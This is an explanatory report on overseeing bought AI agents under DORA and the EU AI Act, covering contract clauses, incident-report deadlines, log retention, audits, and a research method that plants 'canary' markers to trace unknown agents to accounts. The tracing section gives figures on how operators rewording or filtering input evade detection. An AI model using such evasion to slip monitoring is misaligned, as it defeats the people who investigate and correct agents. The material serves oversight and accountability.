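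The cheapest single monitor may not be enough, either. If the vendor's and the wholesaler's checks each miss one dangerous change in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are unrelated. For a €41,500 payment, the second check may be well worth its cost. The benefit shrinks if both checks rely on the same record. A client that reviews Copilot's activity only through Microsoft's log will miss whatever Microsoft's software failed to record.

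Finally, the argument depends on the firms being able to negotiate the cheapest arrangement. The timber merchant is waiting for its money but is not a party to the contract. The wholesaler pays €500 a month, so it will usually have to accept the vendor's published terms or buy another agent with similar ones. Clifford Chance advises clients in this position to limit the agent's authority instead, for example by barring it from irreversible actions. The wholesaler can do that today by removing the agent's permission to change bank details. Banks in the EU have a stronger position because the law requires certain clauses in their technology contracts.

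## Bank outsourcing under the EU's DORA regulation

Many of the clauses in EU banks' contracts come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Since January 2025, it has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms. It follows a long-standing principle of bank regulation that a bank may pay another firm to do part of its work but remains responsible for that work.

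Under DORA, a financial firm that uses outside technology must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its legal obligations. Suppose the wholesaler's bank buys an agent that handles business customers' requests to change their payees' account details. If the agent sends a customer's payments to the wrong account, the bank cannot satisfy its supervisor by blaming the vendor. DORA lets the bank hire another firm to file its incident reports, but the bank is still responsible if one is late. The bank's board bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk.

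The supervisor licenses the bank and usually has no similar authority over the vendor. If outsourcing work also transferred responsibility for it, a bank could pass a legal duty to a firm that nobody supervises. But DORA does not settle who ultimately bears the loss, and the bank can still claim against the vendor under their contract, up to any agreed liability cap.

### When an agent counts as a technology service

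DORA's rules on suppliers cover "digital and data services" that a firm provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. An agent that the vendor hosts fits this definition easily, and so does a model that the bank calls over the internet. If the bank's own programmers build an agent around an open-weight model and run it on the bank's servers, there may be no outside service, though DORA's rules on the bank's own systems still apply. Software that the bank buys once and installs itself is harder to classify. (The EU AI Act adds separate duties, some of which banks can meet through their existing internal controls.)

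The bank must also decide whether the agent supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. Changing payment details probably qualifies, but answering questions on a website probably does not.

This test depends on the work the agent supports, which can be a poor guide to the damage it could do. A bank could reasonably have classed a sales chatbot like Drift as non-critical, even though a thief with the chatbot's token could have copied the bank's customer correspondence. DORA partly makes up for this by requiring firms to limit access to what is needed for approved activities, whether or not the function is critical.

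### The register and the required clauses

Every financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical functions. The firm must report to its supervisor at least once a year on new contracts and types of supplier, and provide the full register on request. It must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a critical function.

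Before signing a contract, the bank has to check that the vendor is suitable and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. For an AI agent, the chain includes the model provider and any cloud host. A bank that has already traced the chain knows which company to contact when something goes wrong.

DORA then sets minimum contents for the contract.

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical functions |
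|---|---|---|
| Service | Description of the service and service levels | Precise performance targets |
| Subcontractors and location | Whether the vendor may subcontract critical work, and on what terms; where it works and stores data | |
| Incidents | Help from the vendor, free or at a price fixed beforehand | Notice of anything that might materially affect the service |
| Inspection | Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Ongoing monitoring; access, inspection and audit by the bank, its chosen auditor and the supervisor |
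| Security | Protection of data | Tested contingency plans; participation in the bank's simulated attacks |
| Ending the contract | Termination rights; return of data in an accessible form | A transition period in which the vendor keeps working |

A bank's right to a vendor's help during an incident is valuable because it covers even non-critical services. The vendor cannot wait until an incident occurs to set its price for searching the agent's log.

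DORA's list of required clauses omits some of those drafted earlier for the wholesaler. It does not specify what an agent's log must contain or how long the vendor must keep it, so a bank that signs only the minimum could have an unrestricted right to inspect a log that the vendor deletes after a week. The list also doesn't require the vendor to pause the agent on request, so the bank would have to negotiate for that. DORA does require the bank to design its network connections so that it can cut them instantly, which should let it shut the agent out of the bank's own systems.

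The exit clause may be harder to use with an agent than with ordinary software. A bank must plan how it would move a critical service to another vendor or take it back in-house. If the agent has replaced the ten clerks who used to change payment details, a transition period won't help unless the bank can find another agent or people who still know the work.

### How late notice uses up the bank's time

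*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets deadlines for the three reports a bank must send its national supervisor about a major incident. The first notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may not do so for the first two reports.

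In this invented case, a model update makes the bank's agent misread account numbers.

| Time | Event | Time left for the first notification |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The vendor discovers the fault and tells no client. | Not yet running |
| Tuesday 14:00 | A customer complains, and the bank finds several wrong payments. | 24 hours |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The bank asks the vendor how many payments are affected. | 23 hours |
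| Wednesday 08:00 | The vendor replies that there are 2,300. | 6 hours |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major. | 4 hours |
| Wednesday 13:00 | The first notification is due. | None |
| Saturday 13:00 | The intermediate report is due, if the bank sent the first notification on Wednesday at 13:00. | |
| A month later | The final report, with the root cause, is due. | |

The bank waits 17 of its 24 hours for a number that the vendor could probably have looked up in minutes. The 29 hours before the complaint are worse for the bank's customers, because the agent keeps misdirecting payments, though those hours don't count against the bank's deadline.

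If a bank still cannot tell whether an incident is major when the 24-hour limit expires, it has four hours to report the incident after classifying it as major. A bank that expects to miss a deadline must tell the supervisor and explain why. A slow vendor can therefore delay the report without necessarily putting the bank in breach.

DORA requires a notice clause for critical functions but sets no deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires the bank's policy to ensure that the bank hears of incidents "where appropriate", but it doesn't set a deadline either, so the bank has to negotiate one. With a four-hour clause, the bank would have received a call by 13:00 on Monday, 25 hours before the customer complained.

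The bank may also need the model provider's records for the final report. That report can be due more than a month after the first notification, and a provider that stores prompts for 30 days may have deleted them by then. On the day it discovers the problem, the bank should therefore ask the provider to keep the records.

It may also be unclear whether an agent's mistake is a reportable incident. DORA's general definition requires an event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. A lawyer could argue that misreading a number does not compromise the security of any system. For banks and payment companies, DORA also covers payment incidents "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT is information and communication technology), including those that damage the accuracy of payment data. The 2,300 wrong payments would fall under that definition. An insurer whose agent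 misread the amounts on claims would have a stronger argument that it had nothing to report.

### Audits, pools and certificates

The audit right for critical functions is broad but expensive to use. If a proper audit of the agent's vendor cost €60,000 and the bank paid €40,000 a year for the agent, few banks would order that audit every year. Annual audits would also burden the vendor, since 200 client banks each inspecting once a year could keep an auditor in its offices on most working days.

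The Commission's 2024 rules therefore allow cheaper methods. Banks that share a vendor can organize a pooled audit, which would cost twelve banks €5,000 each in this example. A bank can also use certificates from outside bodies or audit reports from the vendor, but it may not rely on these alone over time. It must check that the documents are current and cover the systems it depends on, and it must keep the right to carry out its own audit. Financial firms with fewer than ten staff may agree to leave inspection to an independent auditor whom the vendor appoints.

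A pooled audit works well for controls that all the vendor's clients share. The auditors can check who may read the logs and whether the vendor tests each model update. They are less likely to discover that the agent ignored one bank's rule about changes above €100,000. To catch that, the bank needs to check a sample of its own changes against the vendor's records, much as the outside reviewers did at OpenAI.

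Certificates are even weaker evidence, because they describe the controls an auditor examined at a particular time, which may have been before the latest model update.

The audit right is hardest to use against the model provider, because the bank may have no contract with it. The Commission's rules extend the bank's policy to subcontractors that support critical functions, but a small vendor may be unable to get the model provider to admit its clients' auditors, and a pool of twelve banks may also fail.

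### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

DORA partly addresses this problem by letting public authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. These are the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets (ESMA). They published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, starting from the contracts in financial firms' registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The criteria include how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important institutions depend on it directly or through subcontractors, and how easily they could replace it.

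The list has 19 suppliers. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Several of these sell AI models and agents, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic therefore has an unsupervised vendor, unlike a bank that uses Microsoft's Copilot. Even at Microsoft, the authorities concentrate on services that support critical functions, so an office assistant may get little attention.

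Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). There is no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A supplier may apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months. An AI company might well apply, because supervision could make it easier to sell to cautious banks. The officials' remarks concerned banks' dependence on AI developers and did not cover how a bank should watch an agent for mistakes.

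The authority overseeing a supplier can demand documents, contracts and incident reports, examine records, question the supplier's representatives and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, the authority must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months. A very large company could afford this, though it would probably want to avoid the publicity.

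The authority can then recommend changes, for example to the supplier's security or its use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will comply or explain why not. The daily penalty does not apply if it refuses, but the authority can publicly name it if its explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. These powers give supervisors real influence, but the procedure takes months, which is too slow to contain an incident.

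These powers are even weaker outside the EU. If the authorities designate a non-EU supplier, financial firms can keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. But the authorities can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that control over cloud providers could remain limited. The same would apply to an American AI company whose logs and engineers are in California.

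The authorities also planned to start with only about 30 supervisors in 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Even with staff lent by national supervisors, the examination teams are too small to read agents' logs routinely. They are more likely to check whether a supplier has a sound procedure for reporting faults, which would still be useful to every client.

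### Evidence from the first year

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents under DORA, or 0.18 per firm, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About a third affected more than one country, and the direct effect on customers was generally limited. *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities supervisor, CNMV, says that almost a third (roughly 1,000) were linked to technology suppliers or other outside firms. It also says that reporting practices differed between countries and sectors, so the totals are approximate.

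These figures support DORA's emphasis on suppliers, and ESMA concludes from them that close coordination with suppliers is needed during an incident. But they don't show that the required clauses work. A better test would be whether suppliers took fewer hours to warn their clients after banks rewrote their contracts.

CNMV mentions AI as an emerging security threat, although cyberattacks made up relatively few of the incidents. System failures and external events were the main causes. A faulty agent would more naturally count as a system failure.

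### Bargaining power by law

DORA's main advantage for a client is that a bank doesn't need a large customer's bargaining power to get the clauses the regulation requires. Cognition's published terms, for example, give the client no audit right. A bank with forty employees could not lawfully use an agent for a critical function on those terms alone, so the vendor would have to add the right or lose the sale. The wholesaler can't make that argument and has only the audit clauses it can negotiate.

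However, if serving a small bank means accepting inspections and preparing for simulated attacks, a young vendor may charge more or sell only to larger clients. A bank's size also still matters, since the largest US banks were consulted about Anthropic's data retention terms without the help of a European law.

US regulators rely more on the bank's judgment. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. It adopts the same principle, that hiring another firm does not reduce a bank's responsibility, and covers many of the same topics, including checks before signing, audit rights and termination. But because it is guidance, it lists clauses that a bank should consider without requiring them. A bank that cannot get a clause has to decide whether to accept the contract without it.

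US rules on incident notice are more direct in one respect. A 2021 rule gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator of a serious incident. It also requires many of their suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible when an incident has materially disrupted or degraded a service for at least four hours, or is likely to. The suppliers' duty would help a bank whose agent had stopped working, but it might not help if the agent was running at full speed and misreading account numbers, since the supplier could argue that the service was never disrupted.

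DORA gives the wholesaler no rights against its own vendor, but the wholesaler may still benefit if the vendor also sells to banks. Once the vendor has set up an emergency line and a way for clients to inspect its logs, extending them to another client costs little. The wholesaler should therefore ask for the version of the contract that the banks sign.

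## The EU AI Act: monitoring and logs divided between provider and deployer

Under the EU AI Act, a client's protection depends on the agent's purpose, whereas DORA protects a bank whatever its agents do. If the purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, the Act divides logging, monitoring and incident reporting between the agent's "provider" and its "deployer", whether the firms are small or large. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027.

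The provider is normally the vendor, and the deployer is the client. The company that makes the underlying model is only a supplier to the vendor, unless it also sells the agent.

### Which business agents are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk fields, which include education and employment, as the law firm Garrigues notes in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. For employment, the annex covers AI meant for selecting applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, evaluating workers, or assigning them tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, but few office agents are safety components.

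| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Processes invoices | No |
| Writes software | No |
| Talks to website visitors and passes on sales leads | No |
| Searches a firm's files and mail | No, unless the firm uses it to assess staff or applicants |
| Detects payment fraud | No |
| Scores a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Ranks or rejects job applicants | Yes |

The ordinary uses of Cursor, Drift and Microsoft 365 Copilot are not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not have covered those incidents even if the duties had been in force. The list is based on an agent's purpose, regardless of how much the agent can access, so a coding agent that can delete a company's database is not high-risk. An agent that ranks applicants for a cleaning job is high-risk even if it cannot change any records.

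A vendor can also argue that an agent in a listed field is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. This exception never covers an agent that profiles people, and agents that rank applicants usually do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplifies the paperwork, but the vendor must still write down its reasons before it sells the agent, and national authorities can ask to see them.

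### How the Act divides the work

| Duty | Vendor (provider) | Client (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Making logs | Build the agent so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | None |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, where under its control (Article 19) | At least six months, where under its control (Article 26(6)) |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the agent's performance after sale (Article 72) | Monitor the agent according to the instructions for use (Article 26(5)) |
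| Stopping | Build in a way to interrupt the agent (Article 14) | Suspend use if following the instructions may create a risk (Article 26(5)) |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities and investigate (Article 73) | Tell the vendor, then the authorities (Article 26(5)) |
| Suppliers | Sign a written agreement with each (Article 25(4)) | None |

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system and support monitoring by both the vendor and the client. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether the log must include the model's input and output text. A vendor could argue that a list of scores and times is enough, although nobody could use it to explain why an application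 was rejected.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* quotes a definition of monitoring after sale in which the vendor collects and reviews "experience gained from the use" of its systems to tell when they need correcting. Some of this experience may come from clients.

The client has to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law provides for stopping AI systems, law professor Perez (2026) points out that the vendor writes those instructions and that the client has no independent way to find risks the instructions miss. If the instructions tell an employer to check for failed tasks but not to compare how many men and women reach an interview, the employer can follow them exactly and miss discrimination. The Act does require the instructions to describe known and foreseeable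 risks, which helps if the vendor has identified the relevant ones.

The written agreement with suppliers must specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies, so a vendor needs such an agreement with its model provider. It also introduced fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the maximum, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000. The client is not a party to this agreement. Perez adds that the Act does not require the agreement to cover what the firms owe each other when somebody has to stop the system.

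### Who keeps the recruitment agent's logs

Suppose the wholesaler, whose invoice agent is not high-risk, also subscribes to a recruitment agent. The vendor hosts the agent and uses a model from a model provider. The agent reads each application, scores it, and marks the applicant "interview" or "rejected" in the wholesaler's personnel system, which runs on a host platform. The agent signs in there as "svc-recruit".

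| Record | Who holds it | Duty to keep it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applications read, scores, planned steps and tool calls | Vendor | At least six months |
| Prompts and model output | Model provider, if it stores them | None directly; the vendor can ask for one in the written agreement |
| Status changes made by svc-recruit | Wholesaler and host platform | Probably none |
| Any part of the agent's log that the vendor exports | Wholesaler | At least six months |

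Article 26 probably does not require the wholesaler to keep its own record of the status changes, because it covers only logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", and the personnel system is a different program. The personnel system's audit log is the only evidence of the agent's actions that the vendor does not control, yet the wholesaler could delete it after 30 days without breaching Article 26. Other laws, such as those on employment records, may require the wholesaler to keep the log longer.

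The vendor's duty is also limited to logs under its control, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. This limit is sensible, but when the vendor holds the entire log, the client has nothing to keep, and neither article entitles the client to a copy. If the model provider stores nothing because of a zero data retention agreement, the vendor's log may be the only record of the agent's reasons.

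Article 13 helps a little by requiring the vendor's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the client can collect, store and interpret the logs. But a vendor that offers no way to export logs could argue that it has nothing to describe. A national authority can demand the vendor's logs with a reasoned request, but the wholesaler cannot.

The Act gives clients a small reason not to ask for the log. Once the wholesaler has an export, it must keep it for at least six months and protect the applicants' personal data, duties it doesn't have if the log stays with the vendor.

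The gap matters in practice when a rejected applicant complains. The wholesaler must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. An applicant seriously affected by the decision can ask the wholesaler for a clear explanation of the agent's part in it. The wholesaler can see from its own record that svc-recruit rejected the applicant at 09:14 on a Thursday, but the reason is in the vendor's log. The contract therefore needs the same right of access that was drafted earlier for the invoice agent.

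The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If the wholesaler reviews its hiring every December, the vendor may already have deleted the logs from the spring. A year would suit recruitment better, although data protection law may limit how long either firm can keep applicants' details.

### When the agent treats applicants unfairly

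Suppose the vendor moves the recruitment agent to a new model on 1 March 2028. The new model gives much lower scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children. On 10 April, the wholesaler's personnel manager notices that hardly any women have reached an interview since February.

A breach of EU discrimination law can be a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But the manager cannot yet be sure that there has been a breach. Perhaps few women applied, or few of those who applied had a forklift licence. Article 26 deals with this uncertainty quite well, because it does not require proof. If the wholesaler has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the national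 market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules.

Once the wholesaler does identify a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, and then the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the wholesaler itself. Otherwise the vendor makes the formal report. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires it as soon as the vendor has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and sets outer limits:

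| Incident | Latest report after the firm becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The 15 days are much longer than the 24 hours that DORA generally allows a bank. They run from the day the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the wholesaler identifies the incident on 10 April but doesn't tell the vendor until 20 April, the vendor may have only until 25 April. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 starts the period when the vendor itself becomes aware, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. That would give the vendor until 5 May, but planning for 25 April would be safer.

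The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, because investigators may need the March version of the agent to reproduce the low scores.

A vendor that takes corrective action must also inform its clients. Microsoft repaired the gap in Copilot's audit log without telling customers, and a similar duty would have made not telling them harder to justify. However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems. Other employers could also keep using the recruitment agent for weeks while the vendor decides whether anything needs correcting.

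If the same company makes both the model and the agent, it usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the vendor's country. A Spanish authority might therefore first hear about a fault in an Irish vendor's agent from the Spanish client. The July amendment also lets the AI Office order these companies to explain their systems and retain any data the office needs to assess compliance. This could preserve logs that the vendor would otherwise delete after six months.

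### Why the vendor hears first, and what Perez would change

Articles 26 and 73 don't include a reason why a client must tell the vendor before the authority, but there are practical ones. The vendor has the log, so it may be able to establish within hours whether the new model caused the low scores. It can pause the agent for every client, while the wholesaler can stop only its own use. The vendor also has to write the formal report, so it needs the facts early.

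However, the vendor has an interest in describing the incident as minor. Perez proposes that clients report serious incidents to the vendor and the authority at the same time. The client must already contact the authority immediately after the vendor, so this might bring its report forward by only a few hours. The greater benefit would be that the vendor could not first talk the client out of calling the incident serious. The authority would probably receive more mistaken reports, but that seems acceptable in return.

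Perez would also let clients see how the vendor validated and tested the system. Vendors must already document this, including any measurements of discriminatory effects, and give the documents to an authority on request. If the wholesaler could read them too, it could check whether the vendor had tested the agent on applicants with career breaks. Perez accepts that access should depend on the client's role and the sensitivity of the material, but would not let a vendor avoid scrutiny just by labelling a document sensitive. A small wholesaler might struggle to interpret test results, but a large employer could hire someone to read them. The vendor might then improve the agent for all its clients in response to that employer's questions.

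Perez argues for both changes by comparing buyers of AI systems with airlines. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it can challenge the manufacturer's account because it has its own maintenance engineers and flight data, and because independent investigators examine accidents. Buyers of AI systems usually have to accept the provider's account because they cannot inspect the model.

A further proposal would require the authority to evaluate a system and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date if a client provides credible evidence that the system may need to be stopped. None of these changes would give the client the vendor's log, which the personnel manager needs most on 10 April.

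*The Law of Stop* also includes a large study of past incidents, but the study is weak evidence about agents that firms buy. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of these cases, a stop was possible but somebody lacked the means, and the missing element was legal authority in 506 of the 632, which seems to favour new legal powers. Among systems that act by themselves, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 systems were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles and robots.

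Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping a system. The AI Act is one of them. It provides for a "stop" button on high-risk systems and a duty on deployers to suspend use. But it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, and an agent may already have sent instructions that other systems will carry out.

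### When a client becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a client takes over the vendor's duties, possibly without meaning to, if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

| What the wholesaler does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Asks the agent for ten candidates instead of five, as the instructions allow | Remains the deployer |
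| Offers the agent to other firms under its own name | Becomes the provider |
| Retrains the agent on its past hiring decisions, which the vendor's assessment did not foresee | Probably becomes the provider |
| Uses its general office assistant to rank applicants | Probably becomes the provider |

When a client rebrands a system, the contract can leave the duties with the original vendor, according to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. It is less clear what counts as a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. A client could probably take on the duties by accident most easily with the office assistant, because an employee can turn it into a recruitment tool by uploading a folder of CVs and asking for the best five. It is unclear whether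 doing this once would be enough to shift the duties.

As the new provider, the wholesaler would have to document the system, assess whether it complies, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The original vendor must help. Under the July amendment, that help includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. But the vendor does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the maker of a general office assistant has an obvious reason to include that in its terms.

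Perez objects that these rules can shift the duty to act onto the firm less able to stop the system. The wholesaler would be legally responsible for monitoring an assistant that still ran on the original vendor's servers, where most of its records would stay. For a small firm, the safest course is to forbid staff to use general assistants for hiring.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until the necessary standards and guidance were available, or until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment agents. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026.

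| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73, at least on paper |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on vendors' monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 13, 14, 19, 25 and 26 for systems in the Annex III fields |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older systems intended for public authorities |

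The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so a vendor's duties to monitor its high-risk systems and report serious incidents formally began in August 2026. These duties probably have little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's amendment, this exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. An employer could therefore subscribe in 2029 to a recruitment agent launched in 2027, and neither the employer nor the provider would have any of the logging duties described above.

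This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027, but the exemption may not last long for agents. Replacing the model can change every applicant's score, so a vendor would find it hard to call the change insignificant. A client should ask for the launch date and a list of later changes, and put the logging duties in the contract in case the exemption still applies.

### Voluntary guidance for other agents

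For the invoice agent, the wholesaler has to rely on voluntary guidance. The framework from Singapore's IMDA covers agents in any field. It advises checking a product's logging before buying, which addresses the problem the AI Act leaves open when a vendor holds all the logs.

A vendor can ignore this advice without penalty. Perez lists Singapore among the countries that had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, though its existing laws, including those on personal data, still apply to agents. In 2026, the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance on adopting agents, which is also voluntary.

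The wholesaler can still use both documents when it negotiates. A vendor that refuses to provide tool-call logs has to explain why it cannot follow a government's published advice. If the vendor also sells a recruitment agent in the EU, it will need to build automatic logging for that product by December 2027, and the wholesaler can ask for the same logging.

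## Matching the records of two firms: identifiers, shared traces and tracing requests

Even if the wholesaler and its vendor both keep complete logs, somebody has to work out which entries belong to the same task. The two firms can make this easy by agreeing on identifiers in advance. Matching is much harder when the affected firm has no agreement with whoever runs the agent, or doesn't know who that is. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records in July 2026 through stolen credentials that both had found.

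### Tracing an unknown agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a procedure for finding the account behind an unknown agent. It involves five parties: the agent, its operator, the model provider, the victim, and an authority that makes requests on victims' behalf, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The operator runs the agent and holds the account with the model provider, so the operator of a bought agent is often its vendor. (The paper itself uses "vendor" for the model provider.)

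The victim and the authority can see what the agent does, but not which model it uses or whose account it runs on. The model provider can't see those actions and runs many sessions at once, so it has very little to search for when someone complains that "an agent sent us 300 emails".

The proposed solution is to give the agent something distinctive to read. If the agent passes this text to its model, the text ends up in the model provider's log, next to the account name. The paper calls such a marker a canary. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending the timber merchant reminders about an invoice that doesn't exist:

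1. The merchant complains to its email host, which acts as the authority. The host answers the next reminder with a message containing an invented case number, "RMA-7T4Q19".
2. The host notes that the agent received the message at 14:03. It asks each participating model provider to search for the case number between 14:02 and 14:05.
3. Each provider searches the text that went into its models in those three minutes. The host sees none of it.
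4. A provider that finds the case number can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or give the result to the host for legal action.

If the agent doesn't accept replies, the authority has to leave the marker somewhere the agent is likely to go next, such as a file on a server it is about to search. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the marker, and the search for the marker finds nothing.

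The authority can trace a session without planting anything if the agent has already read a long piece of text that no other session contained at the time. For example, a model provider that still had its log could find the invoice agent's session by searching for a sentence from the forged letter.

### How well the markers worked

Searching for exact codes worked very well when the operator wasn't trying to hide. The search recovered every code that the researchers put into simulated conversations and into web servers that a hacking agent was attacking. Codes in web pages were less reliable, because some agents have a model extract the main points of a page first. The eight best of 30 placements each survived this extraction more than 60% of the time, so an authority would want to plant several codes.

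An operator trying to hide can use software to reword all incoming text, which destroys an exact code. For such cases, the researchers used traits of the content, such as an angry tone or the layout of a page. These traits are common, so the authority picks several at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret. The provider then looks for sessions that show most of them. In the tests below, the authority planted five traits, and the provider had to find at least four of them, or at least three in conversations.

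| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting by an operator who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were active in the period searched, a false match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches. With nine traits planted and six required for a match, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the provider then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Either way, a person has to check the candidates before anyone suspends an account.

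Hiding also has drawbacks for the operator. With nine traits and six required, an operator who discarded every conversation that might be marked would also discard 84% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers filtered identifying codes out of what the hacking agent read, it solved 27% of its tasks instead of 46%. With a filter designed to find the researchers' own codes, it solved only 9%.

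These results come from simulations. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent ran on a small model, and no commercial model provider searched its real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the traits easier to find.

### Limits of the procedure for bought agents

The search works only if a model provider hosts the model and has kept the text. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no log with anyone else. A provider usually has no text to search under zero data retention. If the operator buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request has to go to AWS instead of Anthropic.

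When a firm buys an agent from a vendor, matching the records usually identifies the vendor's account with the model provider. If the vendor serves 300 clients through that account, the model provider may not know which client the agent was working for. The vendor has to look up the client in its own log or attach a different code to each client's calls.

The procedure also depends on the model provider answering honestly and on someone deciding who may submit tracing requests. Without such limits, a competitor could plant a marker to find out who is behind a lawful research agent. The researchers want providers to accept requests only from authorized parties, log the requests, and review each match before acting on it.

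Investigators can already trace individual agents using platform records, payment trails and court orders. The researchers argue that this takes a separate investigation each time, which won't be practical when there are many more incidents. This is a good reason to develop the procedure, but a client and vendor with a contract can use something much simpler.

### One identity per agent and one identifier per task

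Like IMDA, Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent's identity to a named owner. They also recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, and say that mature standards for this already exist. If an agent works for several people, the firm must also record whom each task was for.

Even if the invoice agent had its own identity, its entries would not show which task caused a particular change. To link a change to a task, the firms need a trace identifier, a code attached to one task and passed along with each step.

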